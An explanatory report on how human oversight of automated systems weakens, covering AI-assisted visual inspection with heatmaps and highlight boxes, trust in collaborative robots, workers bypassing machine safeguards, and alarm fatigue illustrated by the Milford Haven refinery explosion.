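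Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers slipped 50 cancer cases and 50 healthy ones into a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare, over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. The images were the same, so harder cases can't explain the difference, but the radiologists may have tried harder when they knew they were being tested.

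A good classifier can make this problem worse by removing most of the defects before the inspector sees them. Let $p$ be the share of parts that are defective, and let $H$ and $F$ be the classifier's hit rate and false-alarm rate. If the line diverts every flagged part, the share of defective parts among the rest is

$$p' = \frac{p(1-H)}{p(1-H) + (1-p)(1-F)}$$

The AI in the Siemens experiment caught about 93% of defective boards and wrongly flagged about 2% of good ones. If one board in 100 were defective, about one in 1,400 of the boards it passed would be defective. An inspector checking those passed boards at five seconds each, the typical pace of the Siemens workers, would come across a defect about once every two hours.

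People can be very bad at finding targets this rare. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A trained inspector may well do better than people playing a game, but also has harder defects to find, since they are the ones the classifier missed.

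Fewer defective boards would still leave the factory, because only about seven of the 100 defective boards in a batch of 10,000 would get past the classifier. But the inspector has become a weak safeguard, and would probably not catch many more defective boards if the classifier began to miss a new type of defect.

The German switch factory avoids this problem by sending workers only the parts its AI holds back. With the same illustrative figures, about 35% of the flagged boards would be defective, so the inspector would see defects often. But no inspector would see the seven defective boards the classifier cleared.

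### Heatmaps at Siemens

Showing inspectors what a verdict was based on may help them check it. A heatmap colours the areas of an image that most affected the AI's score, which shows the inspector where to look but not what is wrong there. To test whether this helps, Senoner and colleagues randomly assigned 48 experienced Siemens workers to see either the quality score alone or the score with a heatmap. Each worker inspected the same 200 boards, 28 of them defective.

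| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards that a worker rejected and the share of good boards that the worker approved. Workers who saw only the score did worse on this measure than the AI would have done alone. They missed about five of the 28 defective boards, while the AI missed two, so they must have approved at least three boards that the AI had correctly flagged.

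The heatmaps also seem to have helped workers catch the AI's mistakes, but the AI made very few. The reported rates imply that it missed two defective boards and wrongly flagged three good ones. On average, workers with heatmaps overruled 4.8 of these five verdicts, compared with 4.3 for workers without them. Workers without heatmaps also overruled about 13 of the 195 correct verdicts, while workers with them overruled about three. So roughly 95% of the improvement came from workers overruling fewer correct verdicts. Automation bias was a minor problem in this experiment, and the workers' main mistake was trusting the AI too little.

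Senoner is also the chief executive of EthonAI (Senoner and Feuerriegel, *Augmented intelligence*) and so may have a commercial interest in the result. But the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and the improvement was large. When they repeated the task online with people who had no factory experience, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, close to the 7.7 points for the Siemens workers.

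In another experiment in the same paper, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again helped overall, raising balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed 82% of the AI's correct verdicts, compared with 72% without them, but they overruled 51% of its wrong ones, compared with 58%. Heatmaps seem to have made them more willing to agree with the AI whether or not it was right.

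### Highlights in the chocolate factory

Müller and colleagues could study wrong explanations more closely because they controlled where the highlights appeared. In half of each experiment, people saw a red box around the supposed fault whenever the AI flagged a mould. Sometimes the AI correctly flagged a faulty mould, but the box was around a bar with no fault. The table gives the share of wrong decisions in each situation.

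| What the AI did | Exp. 1, no box | Exp. 1, box | Exp. 2, no box | Exp. 2, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged a faulty mould, box on the fault | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Flagged a faulty mould, box in the wrong place | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Cleared a faulty mould | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Cleared a sound mould | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Flagged a sound mould | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

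The "no box" figures in the second row come from the same kind of mould with the box hidden. Moulds that the AI had cleared never had boxes, so the "box" figures in their rows come from the half of the experiment in which flagged moulds had boxes. Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant.

Boxes made people faster overall, cutting the average decision time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds in Experiment 1 and from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds in Experiment 2. They also reduced total errors, because most boxes were in the right place. But when a box was misplaced in Experiment 2, people missed more than half of the faults, even though the AI had correctly told them the mould was faulty.

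Eye tracking helps explain why. When the box was in the wrong place, people in Experiment 2 looked at the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box. They looked at the real fault in only 54% of these cases, compared with 75%. They seem to have checked the boxed bar, found nothing wrong and concluded that the AI was mistaken. Blindly accepting the AI's verdict would have led to the right decision, because the mould did have a fault. The harm came from letting the box guide where they looked, and Müller and colleagues found little sign that people trusted the AI too much.

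The results also give a rough idea of how accurate highlights need to be. In Experiment 2, a correct box reduced missed faults by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one increased them by 24.8. If a share $m$ of the boxes on faulty moulds are misplaced, the overall change in missed faults is

$$24.8m - 30.8(1-m)$$

This is zero when $m$ is about 0.55, so boxes would reduce missed faults as long as fewer than about 55% of them were in the wrong place. In the experiment, about 18% were. People would probably pay less attention to boxes that were often wrong, so the true limit is uncertain. If the AI always puts the box in the wrong place for one type of defect, inspectors could also miss that type repeatedly while their average results improve.

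### Why the results differ

Both studies found that people miss fewer defects when the AI is right and highlights the right place. This was usually the case at Siemens, where about 97% of verdicts were correct, so the overall benefit was large. Müller and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately included many wrong verdicts and misplaced highlights.

The studies differ on what happens when the AI is wrong. Siemens workers with heatmaps corrected more of its errors, while boxes made no significant difference to how often chocolate inspectors erred on moulds the AI had wrongly flagged or cleared. Experience probably isn't the main reason, since heatmaps also helped people with no factory background do the Siemens task. Time may matter more. Siemens workers had about ten seconds per board and a faultless board to compare it with, whereas the chocolate inspectors had five seconds to search 81 nearly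 identical bars. A heatmap may also show a faint warning on a board the AI clears, but the chocolate inspectors saw no box on a mould the AI had cleared. Neither study tested these explanations directly.

Other research suggests that the correction of errors at Siemens was unusual. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and similar highlights. When the task was to judge the image itself, as in inspection, highlights usually helped only if the AI was right. Romeo and Conti's review of 35 studies found that explanations can make people more accepting of a system without making their decisions more accurate. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a study of 450 nursing students and 12 nurses. Their decisions became much worse when an AI's prediction was wrong, even when the explanatory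 data on display didn't support the prediction. A factory can therefore expect heatmaps to help its inspectors use correct verdicts, but it shouldn't rely on them to expose wrong ones.

### Newer systems and longer use

The Siemens experiment took place in the summer of 2021, and the chocolate study, from 2023, used a simulated AI. Today's inspection systems may make fewer or different mistakes than those in the studies. The way people search an image is unlikely to have changed much, so misplaced highlights probably still do harm, but these results don't show how often that would happen with a current system.

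Recent research on inspection has mostly looked at other questions. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) finds that most papers in the field present heatmaps that seem to mark the right area without checking whether the marked pixels drive the AI's verdict, and it proposes a test for this. Passing such a test wouldn't guarantee that a heatmap is useful, because Müller's review found that technical measures of heatmap quality typically disagree with the results of user studies. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines written explanations that a language model produces for heatmaps, including one of a circuit board. It measures how well people feel they understand the heatmaps and how much they trust them, but not whether people find more defects.

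None of these experiments tracked inspectors' performance over a long period. The Siemens experiment ran for ten days, but each worker did the task only once, with at most 35 minutes for all 200 boards. Sessions in the first chocolate experiment took about an hour, and in the second each person judged 300 moulds. The mammography test ran for nine months, but it compared rare cancers with common ones and didn't track whether radiologists got better or worse.

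Defects were also far more common in the experiments than in most factories, at 14% of the Siemens boards and about two thirds of the chocolate moulds. Senoner and colleagues argue that this hardly affects their comparison, because both groups saw the same images. Their argument is fair for the experiments, but heatmaps might work differently for an inspector who sees one defect every two hours.

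Months of practice could change the results in either direction. Inspectors might learn which shadows or reflections fool the AI and become better at correcting it. They might also find that the area outside the highlight is almost always fine and stop looking there. Müller and colleagues similarly suggest that the gradual differences in how long people searched could turn into distinct strategies if extra checking kept finding nothing. But they also cite evidence that people are reluctant to stop checking even when faults are extremely rare.

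## How reliance on a collaborative robot changes with experience

When a collaborative robot hands parts to a worker for assembly, the worker must stop the arm if it moves wrongly or brings the wrong part, and spot a bad assembly before it leaves the bench. The worker must also leave the robot's safeguards in place, a part of oversight that is easy to forget because it mostly requires no action.

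### Protection that doesn't need attention

Engineers try to keep workers safe even when the workers aren't paying attention. The second part of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, covers the whole robot cell. ISO (2025) says the latest edition of this part deals with hazards from normal use and from misuse that the firm building the cell could reasonably foresee. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, it now includes the rules for collaborative work that ISO used to publish separately. These rules cover three methods: a worker can guide the arm by hand, sensors can slow or stop the arm when someone comes near (speed and separation monitoring), or the designer can limit how hard the arm can push (power and force limiting).

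A simplified calculation shows how distance monitoring works. Suppose a worker walks towards the arm at speed $v_w$ while the arm moves towards the worker at speed $v_r$. The sensors take a time $t_d$ to react, and the arm then brakes steadily for a time $t_b$. To avoid contact, the sensors must react when the two are at least this far apart:

$$S = v_w(t_d + t_b) + v_r t_d + \frac{v_r t_b}{2}$$

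If the worker walks at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves at 1 metre per second, detection takes 0.1 seconds and braking takes 0.4, the required separation is 1.1 metres, plus a margin for measurement error. The safeguard works even if the worker doesn't look up. But someone has to leave the sensor switched on and pointing the right way, and the sensor can't detect whether the arm is holding the right part.

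Limiting force has a similar weakness, because an arm that pushes gently is fairly harmless with a soft gripper but can still cut someone if it carries sharp metal. IDEC, which sells industrial controls, notes that the 2025 standard has dropped the term "collaborative robot" in favor of "collaborative application". This makes sense, since the danger depends on the tool, the part and the task as well as the arm. ANSI, the American standards body, lists cybersecurity requirements among the other changes.

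### How trust rises and falls

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a machine will help when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. Reliance is the behavior that follows. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, report that trust and reliance generally rise together, but that the strength of the link varies widely.

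In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published the classic experiment on how trust changes. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. They completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) report in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that trust rose slowly while the pumps worked, then fell sharply when a pump failed on trials 26 and 40.

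Lee and Moray described these changes with an equation for trust, $T$, on trial $t$:

$$T(t) = \phi_1 T(t-1) + A_1P(t) + A_1\phi_2P(t-1) + A_2F(t) + A_2\phi_3F(t-1) + a(t)$$

- $T(t-1)$ is trust on the previous trial, and $\phi_1$ sets how much of it carries over.
- $P$ is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input. $A_1$ is the weight people give it, and $\phi_2$ adjusts the influence of the previous trial's performance.
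- $F$ records whether a fault occurred. $A_2$ is its weight, which is negative if faults lower trust, and $\phi_3$ adjusts the influence of a fault on the previous trial.
- $a(t)$ is random variation that the other terms don't explain.

Suppose $\phi_1$ is 0.6, $\phi_3$ is zero, and a fault lowers trust by 3 points without affecting output. Trust will be 1.8 points below its usual level on the next trial, then 1.1, then 0.6. The effect of a single fault on trust therefore fades over several trials. This fits the findings of *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), which studied the same simulated plant.

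The equation also implies that trust levels off. If performance stays constant and nothing fails, trust settles where one trial's value equals the next:

$$T^* = \frac{A_1(1+\phi_2)P}{1-\phi_1}$$

Under this model, a worker could trust a robot as much after a few weeks of smooth running as after a year. Yang and colleagues likewise found in earlier work that an average person's trust stabilises with repeated use of the same machine. If checking keeps declining for months after that, rising trust probably isn't the reason, and habit or lost skill is a more likely explanation. But three days of data can't show whether the model still holds after a year. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that simply summing these influences was never justified, and that the equation is tied to the experiment it came from.

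Yang and colleagues studied how single successes and failures of an automated aid change people's trust in it. Over 40 trials, 75 people tried to recognise pictures with help from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Failures changed trust more than successes did, and a failure lowered trust more when the person's final answer was wrong than when it was right. If this applies to robots, a worker who catches a wrong part in time may lose less trust in the robot than one who has to scrap the whole assembly after the same mistake.

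### From trust to use, and from use to checking

People's decisions to use a machine depend on their confidence in their own ability as well as their trust in the machine. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin, 2016) summarises a 1994 paper by Lee and Moray, which found that people often do a task themselves when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in the automation. In Lee's thesis, a model based on trust, self-confidence and personal bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how people used the plant's three automatic controllers.

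A later model by Ji Gao and John Lee treats the preference for automation as trust minus self-confidence. If someone rates their trust in a robot at 7 and their confidence in doing the job by hand at 6, their preference for the robot is 1. If their confidence then falls to 4 because they no longer practise, their preference rises to 3, even though the robot hasn't improved and their trust in it is still 7.

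Most people who work beside a robot can't choose between automatic and manual control, because the cell's designer has already divided up the work. Their reliance shows in how often they look at the arm or check what it delivers. The pasteurisation experiments provide some evidence on this. Lee found that people monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, and Muir and Moray (1996) found the same in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. In their experiments, any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust spread to other functions of the same component, but not to independent components.

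By analogy, a worker who sees a robot drop a screw might watch its other movements more closely but still trust the separate camera that checks the finished assembly. A mistake can interrupt the loop that may lead to complacency only if the worker notices it.

These findings may not all apply to today's workers. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with undergraduates and got different results about what trust is based on. Their participants also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike the original participants, who used manual control more.

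### What experiments with robots have measured

In three laboratory experiments, people worked beside a real robot arm. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017) studied how people react to a robot's faults. *Pick the Right Co-Worker* (Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2022) used a camera to estimate where people looked. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2025) tried to estimate trust from body movements.

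| Experiment | People | Time with the robot | What people reported | What researchers observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | 18 | Under 20 minutes | Trust, competence, faults noticed | Whether people needed help |
| Lagomarsino and colleagues | 14 | Two sessions of up to 10 minutes | Trust and workload | Glances and time spent looking at the robot |
| Campagna and colleagues | 14 | 16 cycles of a pouring task | Which robot motion they preferred | Attention, movement, reaction time |

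In Sarkar and colleagues' experiment, a robot called Baxter handed people the pieces of a toy racing car and showed them how to assemble it. For eight of the 18 people, it failed to pick up a piece, gave wrong instructions, or did both. These faults had no significant effect on how trustworthy or competent people found the robot, or on whether they could finish without help.

The experiment had only 18 participants, so it could easily have missed an important effect of faults. Nine participants needed help, and the published test statistic fits only two ways of dividing them between the groups. Either six of the eight people with a faulty robot needed help, compared with three of the other ten, or two of the eight did, compared with seven of the ten. In groups this small, a gap this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

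People also had trouble telling whether the robot was at fault. One of the eight people with a faulty robot noticed nothing wrong, and five of the ten with a fault-free robot thought it had made a mistake. If the other seven noticed a fault, the hit rate was 0.88 and the false-alarm rate 0.50, which gives a sensitivity of only about 1.2. Some participants found the task hard to follow and may have blamed the robot for their own confusion. Most participants were under 25 and worked or studied in science or engineering, and none had the training that a factory worker would normally get.

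Lagomarsino and colleagues compared a human assistant with two versions of a robot assistant. People spent more time looking at a robot that gave no information about what it was doing than at the human. They looked less at a robot that displayed its current action on a screen. This may have made the work less stressful, but it isn't necessarily good for oversight, because the screen can correctly show that the robot is grasping a part even when it is grasping the wrong one.

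The six people who had worked with robot arms before looked at the robot 5.1% less than the eight who hadn't. Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to providing evidence that experience reduces checking, but it compares different people instead of following the same people over time. People who are already comfortable around robots may be more likely to work with them. Looking time also matched reported trust rather poorly. More trust went with less looking in nine of the 14 participants, when chance alone would give about seven.

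Campagna and colleagues had a robot pour a supposedly hazardous chemical into a beaker held by the participant. After each cycle, participants chose between the latest motion and their favourite so far. A computer model predicted these choices with 84% accuracy from the movements of the participant and the robot. But the researchers had only 210 real choices, so they added 630 synthetic examples and labelled each by majority vote of the five most similar real ones. Such examples are probably easier to predict than a new worker's choices, so the model may be less than 84% accurate for new workers.

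The model also predicts which motion people prefer, not whether they would catch an error. When people paid less attention to the task, they typically preferred the new motion, though one participant showed the opposite pattern. Campagna and colleagues want robots to adjust their behaviour during work to increase trust, but a robot that succeeded might also lead people to watch it less.

Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that most studies measure trust with a questionnaire after the experiment, which captures only a single moment. People may also say they trust a robot more than they would when something is at stake, and they can follow a robot they say they trust less. In a home-care experiment that Sarkar and colleagues describe, people rated a faulty robot as less trustworthy, yet more than half of participants followed its odd requests, such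 as pouring orange juice over a plant.

*Assessing Trust in Construction AI-Powered Collaborative Robots using Structural Equation Modeling* (Emaminejad, Kath and Akhavian, 2023) has the same problem despite its larger sample. It surveyed 600 construction professionals, who could watch a short video of such robots before giving their opinions. Their answers show what they think would make a robot trustworthy, but not how closely they would watch one.

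Evidence from working factories would be more useful, but Lagomarsino and colleagues wrote in 2022 that very little research had examined how automated assistance affects people on production lines. They cite interviews with semiconductor factory workers, which suggest that the effect of robots on daily work changes with experience. Interviews can't show how often someone looked at the arm in the first week and again in the sixth month. A 20-minute experiment can't either, and it can't show how someone would react to a first fault after months without one. If experienced workers do look less, they may have learned which movements matter, or they may have stopped checking. To find out which, researchers would need to watch the same people over time and record which errors they catch.

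### When people bypass safeguards

Workers sometimes remove or disable safeguards that were meant to work without their attention. The best figures on this cover industrial machines in general, not robots in particular. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey that Germany's statutory accident insurers conducted between 2020 and 2022 of 839 people, mostly workplace safety professionals. On average, respondents estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 27% of machines, temporarily for certain tasks on 17% and permanently on 10%. A permanent bypass is especially dangerous because the next person to use the machine may not know about it.

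These figures are estimates from people who chose to answer, not inspectors' counts, and they varied widely. For an earlier study, published in 2006, DGUV researchers surveyed about 1,000 experts, investigated about 200 machines, and found that people had bypassed more than a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines. The two studies counted different things, so comparing them can't show a trend, but 57% of the later respondents thought bypassing had become less common over the previous decade.

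People often bypass safeguards more to get work done than because they trust the machine. Of the respondents, 63% said bypassing was most common during troubleshooting, and about half named setup or repair. Workers doing these jobs often need to see a moving part up close, which a closed guard prevents. Respondents reported the most bypassing for movable guards, which 45% said were bypassed frequently or permanently. Only 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats, which get in the way less.

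This is fairly good news for collaborative robots, many of which use sensors instead of fences. But a sensor that slows the arm whenever someone comes near also slows production, so a worker with a production target has a reason to disable it. Workers can also lose protection without touching a safeguard, by gradually standing closer or reaching in earlier when nothing has gone wrong. An arm with distance monitoring would slow down or stop, but one that relies only on force limiting might carry on as usual. If the robot then switched to a sharper part, the worker would get no warning that the habit had become dangerous. The survey didn't cover this habit, or whether people bypass safeguards more as they become familiar with a machine.

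About a quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by a bypassed safeguard at a company they worked for or advised, and another quarter knew of a near miss. In *GERMANY: handling of machine safety devices in question*, EUROGIP (2022) estimates that such tampering causes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal.

Half of the respondents said that a superior had known about a bypassed safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 23% elsewhere, and permanent bypasses were almost twice as common. DGUV sees this as a sign that managers strongly influence safety. That is probably right, but some managers may also have come to accept a practice that was already common when they arrived.

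## How frequent alarms lose their effect

An alarm can stop protecting a plant while it still works as designed, because operators have stopped acting on it. Nobody has to alter the machine, as workers do when they bypass a guard. This is usually called alarm fatigue. After many alarms that needed no action, people respond to new ones slowly or not at all. Operators often have good reason to doubt an alarm, because even a good detector can be wrong most of the times it sounds. The term "alarm fatigue" can therefore mislead, since it suggests that the operators are tired or careless.

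### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector checks a process 100,000 times, and a real fault is present in one in every 1,000 checks. The detector catches 99% of faults and has a false-alarm rate of 2%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,097 | 97,903 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms are real, or about 4.7%. The detector rarely makes a mistake, but it has 999 chances to raise a false alarm for every chance to catch a fault. If $p$ is the share of checks in which a fault is present, and $H$ and $F$ are the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

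$$\frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

Even a detector that caught every fault would raise the share of real alarms only to 4.8%. For half of the alarms to be real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%. If they instead improved the process so that faults were ten times rarer, the share of real alarms would fall to 0.5%. Operators of a more reliable plant therefore have more reason to doubt each alarm. Getty, Swets and colleagues point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that the share of real alarms can be low even with very sensitive detectors and very strict thresholds, because dangerous conditions are usually so rare.

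Designers could raise the threshold, but the detector would miss more faults. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) explains that designers usually avoid this by setting thresholds very low, so the system responds to the slightest deviation. The formula for an inspector's best criterion also applies to detectors. Under this formula, the rates in the example are the right choice if a miss is about 1,800 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible for a reactor that could explode. But the formula assumes that someone acts on every alarm, so it leaves out the chance that a false alarm makes the operator ignore a later real one.

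### Matching, ignoring and checking

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms. The rest answered either all of the alarms or none.

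Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell real alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are real, a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% is right only $0.75^2 + 0.25^2$, or about 63%, of the time. Matching is also dangerous when few alarms are real. In the example, where 4.7% of alarms are real, an operator who matched that rate would act on only about five of the 99 real alarms.

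People also respond more slowly to warnings that are often false. In Getty and colleagues' experiment, participants responded quickly when most warnings were real and slowly when few were. When the share of real warnings was in between, response times split into a fast group and a slow group. The participants' strategies were close to the best possible under the experiment's bonuses and penalties, so slow responses don't necessarily mean someone is inattentive.

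Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found more variation between people. In their simulated chemical plant, 56 students ordered supplies by mental arithmetic while about six containers of finished product went past each minute. A red light meant the alarm system had classified a container as faulty. The students had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass, and could not check it. The system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were real from 10% to 90% by changing how common faulty containers were.

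By the second of two 13-minute blocks, students answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were real, and nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were. Individual students differed widely, although the averages suggest that they matched their response rates to the share of real alarms. Of the 35 students who worked with alarms that were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some, and three answered them all. A plant that tracked only its average response rate could easily miss an operator who ignores almost every alarm.

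Ignoring the alarms made sense in this experiment, because students lost as many points for a needless rework as for a missed fault, and they could use the time to order supplies. In a real plant, a missed fault usually does far more harm than a needless rework. If 4.7% of alarms are real and an operator can't tell which ones, the operator should still answer every alarm when a missed fault does more than about 20 times as much harm as a needless response.

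In a second experiment, 80 students could open an image that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. This took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order supplies. They now checked most alarms even when only 10% were real, and nobody ignored 90% or more of them. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms when 10% were real, but on only 87% when 90% were real. Accuracy was lower because they often acted on the more reliable alarms without checking.

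Checking alarms took time from the other task. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were real, students ordered about 19% fewer supplies than in the first experiment. When the researchers made each check take about 14 seconds, only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. In another experiment, extra work from other tasks did affect how people responded. Plants can probably reduce alarm fatigue by putting the reading that confirms an alarm beside it, though this may work less well when the operator is busy.

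Psychologists call acting on an alarm "compliance" and taking no action while it is silent "reliance". False alarms tend to reduce mainly compliance, and misses mainly reliance. In the first experiment, students let containers with a green light pass as long as green was right at least 86% of the time, however many red lights were false. When green was right only 41% of the time, some began to rework containers with a green light. Manzey and colleagues cite other experiments in which false alarms also weakened reliance.

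A detector that almost never misses can therefore lead operators to neglect both the readings and the alarms. In the example above, its silence is wrong about once in 98,000 checks, so the operator has little reason to watch the readings. When it sounds, it is probably wrong, so the operator has little reason to respond. An AI agent that asks for approval of many harmless actions creates a similar problem.

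Driving experiments also suggest that false alarms are especially harmful. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), early warnings that were 80% reliable helped people spot a hazard about 0.4 seconds sooner when the unreliable ones were only mistimed, but warnings gave no benefit when the errors included false alarms. These results came from two experiments that also differed in how common hazards were, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

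These experiments lasted an hour or two at most. Manzey and colleagues also told students exactly how reliable the alarms were, after a practice round in which a buzzer marked every wrong decision. Plant operators usually have to learn how reliable their alarms are from experience. The experiments don't show how long that takes, or how quickly people start responding again once the alarms improve.

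### Nuisance alarms, floods and standing alarms

A control room alarm can be accurate and still waste the operator's time. VanCamp (2016), in *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, notes that under the American standard ISA 18.2 an alarm must signal a problem that needs a timely response. Many systems also sound alarms for reminders and routine status messages. The share of alarms that need action matters more to the operator than the share that are technically correct, and it may be much lower.

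Alarms that need no action during normal running are called nuisance alarms. The most irritating kind, the chattering alarm, switches on and off repeatedly because a reading hovers around its limit. If a tank's high-level alarm is set at 80%, for example, every ripple on the surface might trigger it. Engineers can stop this by having the alarm clear only below, say, 78%, or by delaying it a few seconds. VanCamp says that in many plants, about ten sources out of thousands produce around 80% of all alarms. In his example, a single source produced 15%.

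In an alarm flood, one failure can set off many alarms, all of them true. When a pump stops, the operator may get separate alarms for the pump, low flow and low pressure. Automatic systems then shut down other equipment, which sets off more alarms. EEMUA 191, a guideline from a British association of industrial equipment users, counts a flood as starting when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes. Operators may believe every alarm in a flood and still not have time to work out which one matters.

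A standing alarm stays on as long as its cause persists, and after about 24 hours engineers call it stale. It may come from a pump switched off on purpose or a fault awaiting repair. An alarm that is already lit can't alert anyone if the same problem gets worse, and a long list of old alarms makes a new one harder to notice. Operators can hide stale alarms from the list, which improves the plant's statistics but doesn't fix any underlying fault.

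A plant's average alarm rate can hide alarm floods. VanCamp gives an example with 16.5 alarms an hour overall, 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 an hour the rest of the time. Operators could manage the alarms most of the time, but keeping up with them was almost impossible during floods, when the plant was in trouble. If the three rates are averages over time, floods took up about 9% of the period and produced more than half of all alarms.

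### The Milford Haven explosion

The best-known alarm flood happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, summarises its investigation in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. An electrical storm disturbed several parts of the plant that morning, and lightning started a fire that shut down the unit supplying the others. By the end of the morning, the only major unit still running was the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

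A control valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel until it was full, then escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. A drum on the way to the flare was meant to catch small amounts of liquid. It overfilled and its outlet pipe broke, releasing about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons. The resulting cloud reached an ignition source about 110 metres away and exploded, about five hours after the trouble began. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

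According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector, an alarm came in every two or three seconds for several hours, and several operators failed to notice the liquid building up in the drum. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms. That is one every 2.4 seconds, which would have given each operator about 4.8 seconds per alarm if they had split the work evenly.

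The alarm priorities did little to help operators separate a threat to the plant from a routine message. The refinery had set 87% of its alarms to "high", according to Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload*. If the 275 alarms had the same mix, an operator who looked only at high-priority ones would still have had about 239 to deal with, compared with about 14 if 5% had been high priority. The real mix during the emergency may have been different.

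Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion. A display also wrongly showed the valve as open, and in its summary HSE criticises the control panel for giving no proper overview of the process. An overview might have helped the operators see that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

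A 1998 study for HSE, cited by Human Factors 101, found that problems like the refinery's were widespread and preventable. The study was based on visits to 15 chemical and power plants and a survey of 96 operators. At Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, operators routinely received at least 300 or 400 alarms a day. During one incident, investigators counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, or about one every five seconds.

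### How many alarms an operator can handle

Milford Haven led HSE to pay closer attention to alarms, and HSE supported the first edition of EEMUA 191 in 1999. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, combines the targets of EEMUA 191 and ISA 18.2.

| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, steady running | About 1 | More than 2 |
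| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time in flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms | Under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Share of alarms from the ten most frequent sources | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Priorities of the alarms that sound | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | – |

EEMUA 191 limits alarms to ten in the ten minutes after a major upset, when operators most need the alarm system and it is most likely to overwhelm them. The operators at Milford Haven received alarms at about 25 times that rate.

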